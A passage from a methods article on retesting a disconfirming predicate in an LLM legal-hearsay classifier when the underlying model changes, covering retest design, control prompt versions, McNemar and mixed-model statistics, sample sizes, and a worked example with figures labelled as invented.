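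A reasoning model can consider the case against a label without being asked, so a disconfirming predicate might only repeat that work. The best evidence for this comes from *DERELAB*, because it tested the same model, Qwen3-32B, with thinking on and off. With thinking on, accuracy rose from 31 to 87 percent after updates that weakened a conclusion and fell from 98 to 88 percent after updates that supported it. This nearly closed the gap between the two, but part of the change came from the model giving up conclusions more often, whether or not the evidence required it.

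Other results are less encouraging. GPT-5-mini, also a reasoning model, had a gap of 67 points. In the first main trial, the reasoning model o1 gained more from the paired predicates than any other model. If reasoning models always weighed the evidence without help, the pairs should have made little difference to o1.

More reasoning doesn't seem to help much once a task is clear. Vaugrante and Hagendorff found that switching from default to low reasoning effort barely changed accuracy or the balance of errors. Both settings include some reasoning, so the result doesn't show what happens without it. Çelebi and Penczynski compared high reasoning effort with none. With the full instructions, high effort changed GPT 5.4's accuracy by at most 1.2 points on any of their three tasks, and none of the changes was significant. Their three other models gained 6 to 9 points from reasoning on the promise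 task, so the GPT 5.4 result may not extend to less capable models.

These figures measure agreement with the right label, not whether the model weighed both sides. A model could reach the right answer without considering the opposite, or consider the opposite and then ignore it. None of these experiments varied reasoning and a disconfirming predicate together, so they can't show that one makes the other unnecessary.

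A veto might still be useful in a model that reasons. GPT-5-mini correctly called 95 percent of the weakening updates weakening, yet gave the right conclusion after only 20 percent of them. A program that acted on these assessments could block many of the conclusions the model failed to withdraw. But GPT-5-mini assessed the updates after stating its conclusions, and most of the models that had to assess them first did much worse. It also recognised only 51 percent of the supporting updates as strengthening, and any of the rest that it called weakening would cause a wrong veto.

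## Testing the method again when the model changes

A disconfirming predicate that helps one model may harm the next, so Sadowski and Chudziak advise designers to check paired predicates on the model they will deploy. Their two trials can't isolate the effect of the model because the wording, software and tasks also changed, so a retest should change only the model.

### Setting up the comparison

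1. Freeze the prompts, the rule and the parser (the program that reads the model's replies).
2. Write new cases that no model can have seen, and have people label them before any model runs.
3. Choose the model in use, its replacement, and at least one open-weight model as an anchor.
4. Write down the main comparison, the largest acceptable loss of recall and the decision rule.
5. Run every version of the classifier on the same cases with every model, several times, within a few days.
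6. Check that the anchor's results match the last test, then compare the versions case by case.

The anchor matters because customers who reach a model through a company's service don't control it. Kaplan (2026), in *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models*, points out that providers update models under unchanged names. One study he cites tested ChatGPT-5 twice under the same name, two months apart, and found that its balance of harmful and helpful behaviour in long conversations had reversed. A provider can also withdraw a model. Anyone who has downloaded an open-weight model can run it unchanged years later, so any change in its results must come from the setup. The anchor should run on the same hardware and software each time, since Xu saw the results of gpt-oss-120b shift after a change of provider.

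Running Llama 3.3 70B and DeepSeek V3 on the hearsay task with the second trial's code would show how much the new wording and software affect the results. Both models were in the first trial and can still be run because their weights are public.

The parser needs a fixed policy for missing and malformed answers. If a new model leaves a field blank more often and the parser treats blanks as false, the classifier will look stricter even though the model's judgment hasn't changed. Counting the blanks for each model reveals this problem.

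New cases are necessary because the hearsay cases in *LegalBench* have been public for years. A model trained on them may get them right from memory, which would make the disconfirming predicate look unnecessary. *FutureBench* (2026), which tests how models handle false information in their prompts, addresses this by including items from after a model's training cutoff. A designer can run both the public and the new hearsay cases. If the replacement model does much better on the public cases than on the new ones, and the old model doesn't, memory is a likely reason.

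It helps to write the cases in matched pairs, as *Calculation and rejection diverge in language models tested at known mechanical limits* (2026) does by giving each flawed problem a valid counterpart. For hearsay, the mechanic's remark could be offered in one case to prove that the driver was warned, and in the other to prove that the brakes were failing. A model that has only become readier to say no will do better on the first case, which is not hearsay, and worse on the second, which is.

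Repeated runs show how much the labels change by chance. Kaplan starts with a null test, which compares two samples from the same unchanged model. The difference should be about zero, and its spread indicates how large a real change must be to stand out. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, gives an example where question difficulty is evenly spread. In it, averaging two runs cuts the variance of the score by a third and averaging four cuts it by half, but no number of runs can cut it by more than two thirds. The remaining variance comes from the choice of questions, so beyond about four runs the money is better spent on new cases.

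Sadowski and Chudziak set the temperature, which controls the randomness of a model's replies, to zero where they could. Miller advises against changing the temperature just to reduce noise. If a model would get one question right 60 percent of the time and another 40 percent of the time at a higher temperature, at zero it may always get the first right and the second wrong, so scores vary more from question to question. A retest should use the temperature at which the classifier will be used.

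### Five versions of the classifier

Comparing the classifier with and without the disconfirming predicate shows whether the predicate helps. Three further versions of the classifier help explain why. The defeater in the table targets ProvesTruth, the condition that fails in the mechanic's case.

| Version | Added to the prompt | Alternative explanation it tests |
|---|---|---|
| No added predicate | Nothing | None (baseline) |
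| Disconfirming predicate | "The party offers the words only to show their effect on the person who heard them" | None (the method itself) |
| Irrelevant predicate | "The person who heard the words was already an adult on the day of the conversation" | The longer list of questions changes the answers |
| Reworded positive predicate | "The evidence helps the party's case only if what the speaker said is true" | A second question about the same condition is enough |
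| Plain instruction | "If in doubt, answer no" | The classifier only becomes stricter |

If the disconfirming answer works as a veto, the reworded positive predicate should be added to the rule as an extra condition. Otherwise the veto would have an unfair advantage, because any condition joined by "and" gives the classifier another chance to answer no, whatever its content. The answer to the irrelevant predicate has to be left out of the rule, since whether the listener was an adult has no bearing on hearsay.

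Suppose adding the disconfirming predicate removes 40 false positives. If adding the reworded predicate also removes about 40, the benefit probably comes just from having the model consider the purpose of the evidence a second time. If adding the irrelevant predicate removes none but makes the model miss as much real hearsay as the disconfirming one does, the longer list is probably causing the misses. Better wording won't fix that, but putting the disconfirming question in a separate call might.

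The comparison with the plain instruction matters most in deciding whether to keep the predicate. If the instruction removes as many false positives and misses no more hearsay than the predicate does, the designer can get the same result without the extra question. The instruction may make the model much stricter or hardly change it, so the designer should compare d′ as well as the error counts. The designer can then use the swapped question, "Is this admissible?", to check whether the model has become biased towards the word "no".

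Each version should run with reasoning on and with it off, or as low as the model allows, because testing only one setting can miss a change in behaviour. Kaplan trained Qwen3.5-9B on medical advice, varying the share that was subtly harmful. With reasoning on, the model behaved like one trained only on correct advice until the harmful share reached 90 percent. With reasoning off, its behaviour shifted steadily as the share grew. Filling the reasoning phase with meaningless text hid roughly half as much of the shift as the model's own reasoning did, although that estimate is less certain.

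Kaplan measured tendencies such as self-interest rather than classification skill, but the same thing could happen to a classifier. A badly worded predicate might do no harm while the model reasons, then start causing misses when someone turns reasoning down to save money. Comparing two similar reasoning settings would not be enough to test this, since Vaugrante and Hagendorff found almost no difference between low and medium effort.

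Testing every combination takes many model calls. *Compound Prompt Constraints in LLM Code Generation* (2026) crossed 27 prompt conditions with 164 problems and five models, for 22,140 evaluations. Running five versions of a hearsay classifier four times on 700 cases, with three models and two reasoning settings, takes 84,000 classifications. A designer on a small budget could repeat only the versions with and without the disconfirming predicate and run the others once.

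Ambiguous cases provide most of the information about the effect of changing models. When Vaugrante and Hagendorff swapped one model for another, 4.1 percent of all verdicts changed, compared with 36.5 percent of verdicts on ambiguous items. A designer can therefore write extra ambiguous cases, as long as they report those results separately from the results for ordinary cases. Otherwise the combined error rate will be higher than the classifier's real one.

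### Comparing the answers case by case

Because every version labels the same cases, the designer can count the labels that each change corrects and spoils. McNemar's test uses only those cases and ignores the ones on which both versions are right or both are wrong:

z = (corrected − spoiled) / √(corrected + spoiled)

If the added predicate made no difference, it would spoil about as many labels as it corrected, and z would be near 0. A value above 1.96 or below −1.96 would arise by chance less than 5 percent of the time. *Repairing LLM-Generated Specifications with Deterministic Diagnosis* (2026) gives an example with 20 problems where a new method corrects 8 answers and spoils 1. Here z is 7/3 (2.33) and the p-value is 0.02.

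With so few disagreements, the formula is only approximate. The exact version of the test calculates the probability that nine fair coin tosses would split 8 to 1 or more unevenly, which is 0.039. Fagerland, Lydersen and Laake (2013), in *The McNemar test for binary matched-pairs data*, found that the exact test is too cautious and so misses real differences. They recommend the mid-p version, which subtracts the probability of the observed split, counted only in the observed direction, from the exact p-value. In the example, this gives 0.039 − 0.018 = 0.021. Across 9,595 scenarios with no real difference, the mid-p test's false alarm rate never exceeded 5 percent.

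The designer should run the test separately on the negatives and the positives. In a single test on all the cases, newly missed hearsay could cancel out corrected false positives, and the method could seem to have no effect even if it changed dozens of labels.

McNemar's test needs one answer per case from each version. When each version is run several times, Miller's approach is to average each case's score over the runs, take the difference between the two versions for each case, and divide the mean difference by its standard error. A majority vote over the runs would allow McNemar's test to be used, but the result would apply to a classifier that takes a majority vote, and the one in use may not.

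Paraphrases of one case don't count as separate cases. Kaplan writes six paraphrases of each question but treats the question as the unit in his statistics. On one reading-comprehension benchmark, Miller found that accounting for related questions tripled the standard error. Twins don't cause this problem when the designer tests negatives and positives separately, because each pair adds only one case to each test.

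Five versions also allow ten pairwise comparisons, and some may look significant by chance. In a simulation in *Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation* (Mandujano Reyes, 2026), comparing four equally good models produced at least one false difference 19 percent of the time. *FutureBench* names one primary test in advance and treats the rest as exploratory. For a retest, the natural primary test is whether the disconfirming predicate changes the number of false positives in the new model.

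For the other comparisons, the designer can use Holm's correction. It multiplies the smallest p-value by the number of tests, the next smallest by one fewer, and so on, stopping at the first result that is no longer significant. *Data Quality in RVL-CDIP* (2026), which compares three prompts for classifying scanned documents, first uses Cochran's Q, an extension of McNemar's test that compares all the prompts at once. It then compares pairs of prompts with McNemar's test and Holm's correction. *evalci* (2026) describes a free Python library that automates the correction and calculates sample sizes.

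### How many cases the test needs

Suppose the disconfirming predicate corrects the label on 6 percent of the negatives and spoils it on 2 percent, a net gain of 4 points. With one run per case, Miller's sample-size formula becomes:

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.06 + 0.02 − 0.04²) / 0.04² ≈ 385

The 1.96 sets the false-alarm rate at 5 percent, and the 0.84 gives the test an 80 percent chance of detecting the gain. A slightly different formula for McNemar's test gives about 390.

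The hearsay set in *LegalBench* has 53 negatives. At those rates, the predicate would correct about three wrong answers and make about one right answer wrong, and the mid-p test would detect the gain only about one time in ten. A test of that size can detect a change as large as o1's in the first trial, but it will usually miss a 4-point change.

*Calculation and rejection diverge in language models tested at known mechanical limits* compares two prompts on one set of 20 flawed problems. The model Fable 5.1 rejected 15 under the first prompt and 18 under the second. The interval for the difference runs from 7 percentage points worse to 37 better, so the test is too small to settle whether the second prompt helped. Another model, Opus 5.5, had already rejected all 20 under the first prompt, so the second could not improve its result.

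Better models require larger tests because they make fewer errors for the predicate to correct. If a classifier's false positive rate is 3 percent, the predicate can't correct 6 percent of the negatives. If it corrects 2 percent and turns 0.5 percent from right to wrong, the test needs about 860 negatives by the same formula. Repeated runs can reduce that number when a model's answers vary a lot. In one of Miller's examples with 198 questions, going from one run to ten lowers the smallest detectable difference from 13.2 percentage points to 7.5.

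The positives need their own sample-size calculation, because failing to find a loss of recall doesn't show that recall hasn't fallen. The designer should first decide how large a loss is acceptable, say 5 points. If the predicate changes the classifier's answer from right to wrong on 3 percent of the positives and from wrong to right on 1 percent, about 270 positives give an 80 percent chance of ruling out a loss greater than 5 points. Such a loss is ruled out if the upper end of a 90 percent confidence interval for the loss is below 5 points.

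### Has the method's effect really changed?

If the predicate significantly reduces false positives in the old model but not in the new one, that doesn't show that its effect has changed. *It's not just p=0.048 vs. p=0.052* (2019) gives an example in which two identical experiments produce p-values of 0.005 and 0.2. The first looks like strong evidence and the second like none, but the two estimates differ by only 1.1 standard errors, which could easily be chance.

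The mistake is common in other fields. *Reporting and misreporting of sex differences in the biological sciences* (Garcia-Sifuentes and Maney, 2021) examined 53 articles that claimed a treatment affected males and females differently. Only 16 reported a significant test of that difference. In 24 of the 53, the researchers had tested the treatment separately in each sex and compared the conclusions.

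The right test directly compares the predicate's effect on the old model with its effect on the new one. For each negative case, the designer subtracts the reduction in the new model's error from the reduction in the old model's error, then averages these differences over all the cases. If the average is further from zero than chance would explain, the effect has changed. Statisticians call this an interaction between the method and the model's generation.

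Interactions are hard to measure because both effects are uncertain. *You need 16 times the sample size to estimate an interaction* (2023) explains that an interaction has twice the standard error of the average effect, so an interaction half as large as that effect needs 16 times as many cases. The increase is smaller when compared with a study of a single model's effect. According to the statistics blog Data Colada, a study of whether a second condition removes an effect needs about twice as many subjects per group as the original study, or four times as many if the condition removes only 70 percent of the effect.

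In the example above, it takes roughly 780 negatives to detect that a 4-point gain has vanished and about 1,600 to detect that it has shrunk by 70 percent. The numbers are somewhat lower if the new model changes its answers less often. Many designers won't have that many cases, but they can still decide whether to use the predicate, because that depends on its effect in the new model and not on whether the effect has changed.

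A claim about generations in general needs several older and several newer models. The usual tool is a mixed model, a regression that allows for differences between cases and between models:

log-odds of a wrong yes = β₀ + β₁·method + β₂·newer + β₃·method·newer + case effect + model effect

Here "method" is 1 when the prompt includes the disconfirming predicate, and "newer" is 1 for the newer models. The coefficient β₁ is the predicate's effect in older models, and the interaction coefficient β₃ is how much that effect differs in newer ones. The case effect allows some cases to be hard for every model, and the model effect allows some models to output yes more readily than others. Both are random effects, so the regression treats the cases and models as samples from larger groups.

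The regression should also let the effect of the method vary from model to model. In the first trial, the pairs removed 14 of o1's false positives and added four to Claude's. If the regression assumed one effect for all the models in a generation, thousands of answers from a few models could make a chance difference between those models look like a difference between generations. In the R package lme4, the whole specification is:

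`glmer(wrong_yes ~ method * newer + (1 + method | model) + (1 | case), family = binomial)`

Repeated runs need one more term, because answers from one model to the same case resemble each other.

Mandujano Reyes treats models as fixed, which suits a comparison of particular models. The term for individual questions matters whether or not models are treated as fixed. When he left it out of a comparison of six models on 1,497 questions, the standard error of a difference between models rose from 0.0130 to 0.0157, so the test lost much of the precision gained from giving every model the same questions.

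### Why absolute and relative reductions can disagree

Suppose a disconfirming predicate cuts the false positive rate from 30 to 15 percent in the old model and from 6 to 3 percent in the new one. The relative reduction is 50 percent in both, but the absolute reduction falls from 15 percentage points to 3. Reporting both figures shows how little is left to gain without suggesting that the method has stopped working, as the absolute figure alone might.

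*Assessing subgroup effects with binary data* (White and Elbourne, 2005) describes a trial that tested whether ultrasound scans could spare infants with suspected hip problems from treatment. Among infants whose doctors strongly suspected a problem, the scans reduced the share treated from 97 to 68 percent. Among those with moderate suspicion, they reduced it from 32 to 28 percent. The absolute reductions clearly differed (p below 0.001), but the relative reductions did not clearly differ (p = 0.14).

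White and Elbourne recommend choosing the measure for the interaction test before seeing the data, and picking the one most likely to be the same in every group. For a veto, that is probably the relative reduction in wrong yeses, since a veto can only remove wrong yeses the model still produces. The mixed model uses odds, which give nearly the same answer as relative reductions when errors are rare. A designer should also report the absolute reduction, because it determines how many errors the extra question prevents.

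### Keeping, narrowing or removing the predicate

The designer should set the rule before the runs, along with the weight given to each kind of error and the expected share of positives in use. The break-even condition uses these values to compare the false positives that the predicate removes with the true positives it loses.

| Result in the new model | Decision |
|---|---|
| False positives fall, the loss of recall is acceptable, the trade passes the break-even condition, and the plain instruction does worse | Keep the predicate |
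| False positives fall, but most of the lost positives are of one recognisable kind | Narrow the predicate and test it on new cases |
| The plain instruction does as well | Remove the predicate and consider the instruction |
| The trade fails the break-even condition, or too few errors remain to justify the extra calls | Remove the predicate |
| The intervals are too wide to decide | Leave the predicate out and collect more cases, unless false positives are very costly |

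Sadowski and Chudziak recommend the smallest set of predicates that covers the necessary conditions, which supports leaving the predicate out in doubtful cases. The designer also then has fewer predicates to check when the model changes again.

Results for each kind of case are worth checking before any decision. In a preliminary run by Kaplan, the overall score across seven tendencies did not change, although two of them had clearly changed. A hearsay predicate could likewise improve accuracy on statements offered for their effect on a listener and reduce it equally on ordinary hearsay, with little change in overall accuracy.

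Some problems will appear only after the classifier is in use. The most serious is falling recall, which is easy to miss because users don't report missing labels. A drop in the share of texts labelled positive is an early sign, although it may also mean that the mix of texts has changed. To check, a person can label a random sample of the texts that the veto blocked and a sample of the other negatives. If more of the blocked labels were correct than expected from the test, the veto is probably too broad for the new model.

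For a pair of exact opposites, the designer can also use the recorded answers to count how often the model answers true to both and how often it answers false to both. An increase in true answers to both means that the veto is acting on more contradictions. An increase in false answers to both suggests that the model has begun to treat "neither" as an answer, which blocks correct labels even without a veto. Neither count needs labelled data, so a program can track both every day and raise an alarm when either moves outside the range seen in the null test.

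### Reading the results for two generations

The results below are invented and assume a test with 400 negatives and 300 positives, one run per case, and reasoning turned on. The disconfirming answer works as a veto. The open-weight anchor model made 52 false positives in the previous test and 54 in this one, so the setup appears not to have changed.

| Version | Old model: false positives | Old model: true positives | Old model: d′ | New model: false positives | New model: true positives | New model: d′ |
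|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No added predicate | 120 | 279 | 2.0 | 24 | 288 | 3.3 |
| Disconfirming predicate | 60 | 273 | 2.4 | 14 | 276 | 3.2 |
| Irrelevant predicate | 116 | 277 | 2.0 | 23 | 279 | 3.0 |
| Reworded positive predicate | 104 | 272 | 2.0 | 20 | 283 | 3.2 |
| Plain instruction | 62 | 243 | 1.9 | 13 | 277 | 3.2 |

The predicate was clearly worth using with the old model, where it removed 60 false positives and lost 6 true positives. The plain instruction removed almost as many false positives but lost 36 true positives, so the predicate did more than make the classifier stricter. The irrelevant predicate removed only 4 false positives and the reworded one only 16, which suggests that the disconfirming content produced most of the gain.

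The new model starts with only 24 false positives. Suppose the case-by-case answers show that the predicate corrected the labels of 14 negatives and made 4 correct ones wrong. McNemar's test gives a mid-p value of 0.02, so the reduction in false positives is probably real. Among the positives, the predicate corrected 3 labels and made 15 correct ones wrong, a net loss of 12 correct labels, with a mid-p value of 0.004. The estimated loss of recall is 4 points, and the upper end of the 90 percent interval is 6.3 points, above the 5-point limit.

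Whether the method's effect has changed depends on the measure. The absolute reduction in false positives fell from 15 points to 2.5, a difference far too large to be due to chance. The relative reduction fell from 50 to 42 percent, a difference that chance could easily produce (p is about 0.5). The veto may therefore still remove about the same share of false positives, but there are now far fewer to remove.

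The new model lost 12 true positives for hearsay with the disconfirming predicate and 9 with the irrelevant one, so most of the loss may come from having one more question to answer. Narrowing the disconfirming predicate would probably not recover most of those true positives.

If both kinds of error are equally serious and the texts being classified resemble the test set, the predicate now fails the break-even condition because it adds 12 misses to remove 10 false positives. If only 10 percent of the texts are hearsay, it would remove about 22 false positives per 1,000 texts and lose 4 true positives. That would be a net improvement, but the plain instruction would remove about 25 false positives and also lose about 4 true positives. In either case, the designer should remove the predicate from the new model's prompt, and add the plain instruction only if hearsay is rare or false positives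 are the more serious error.
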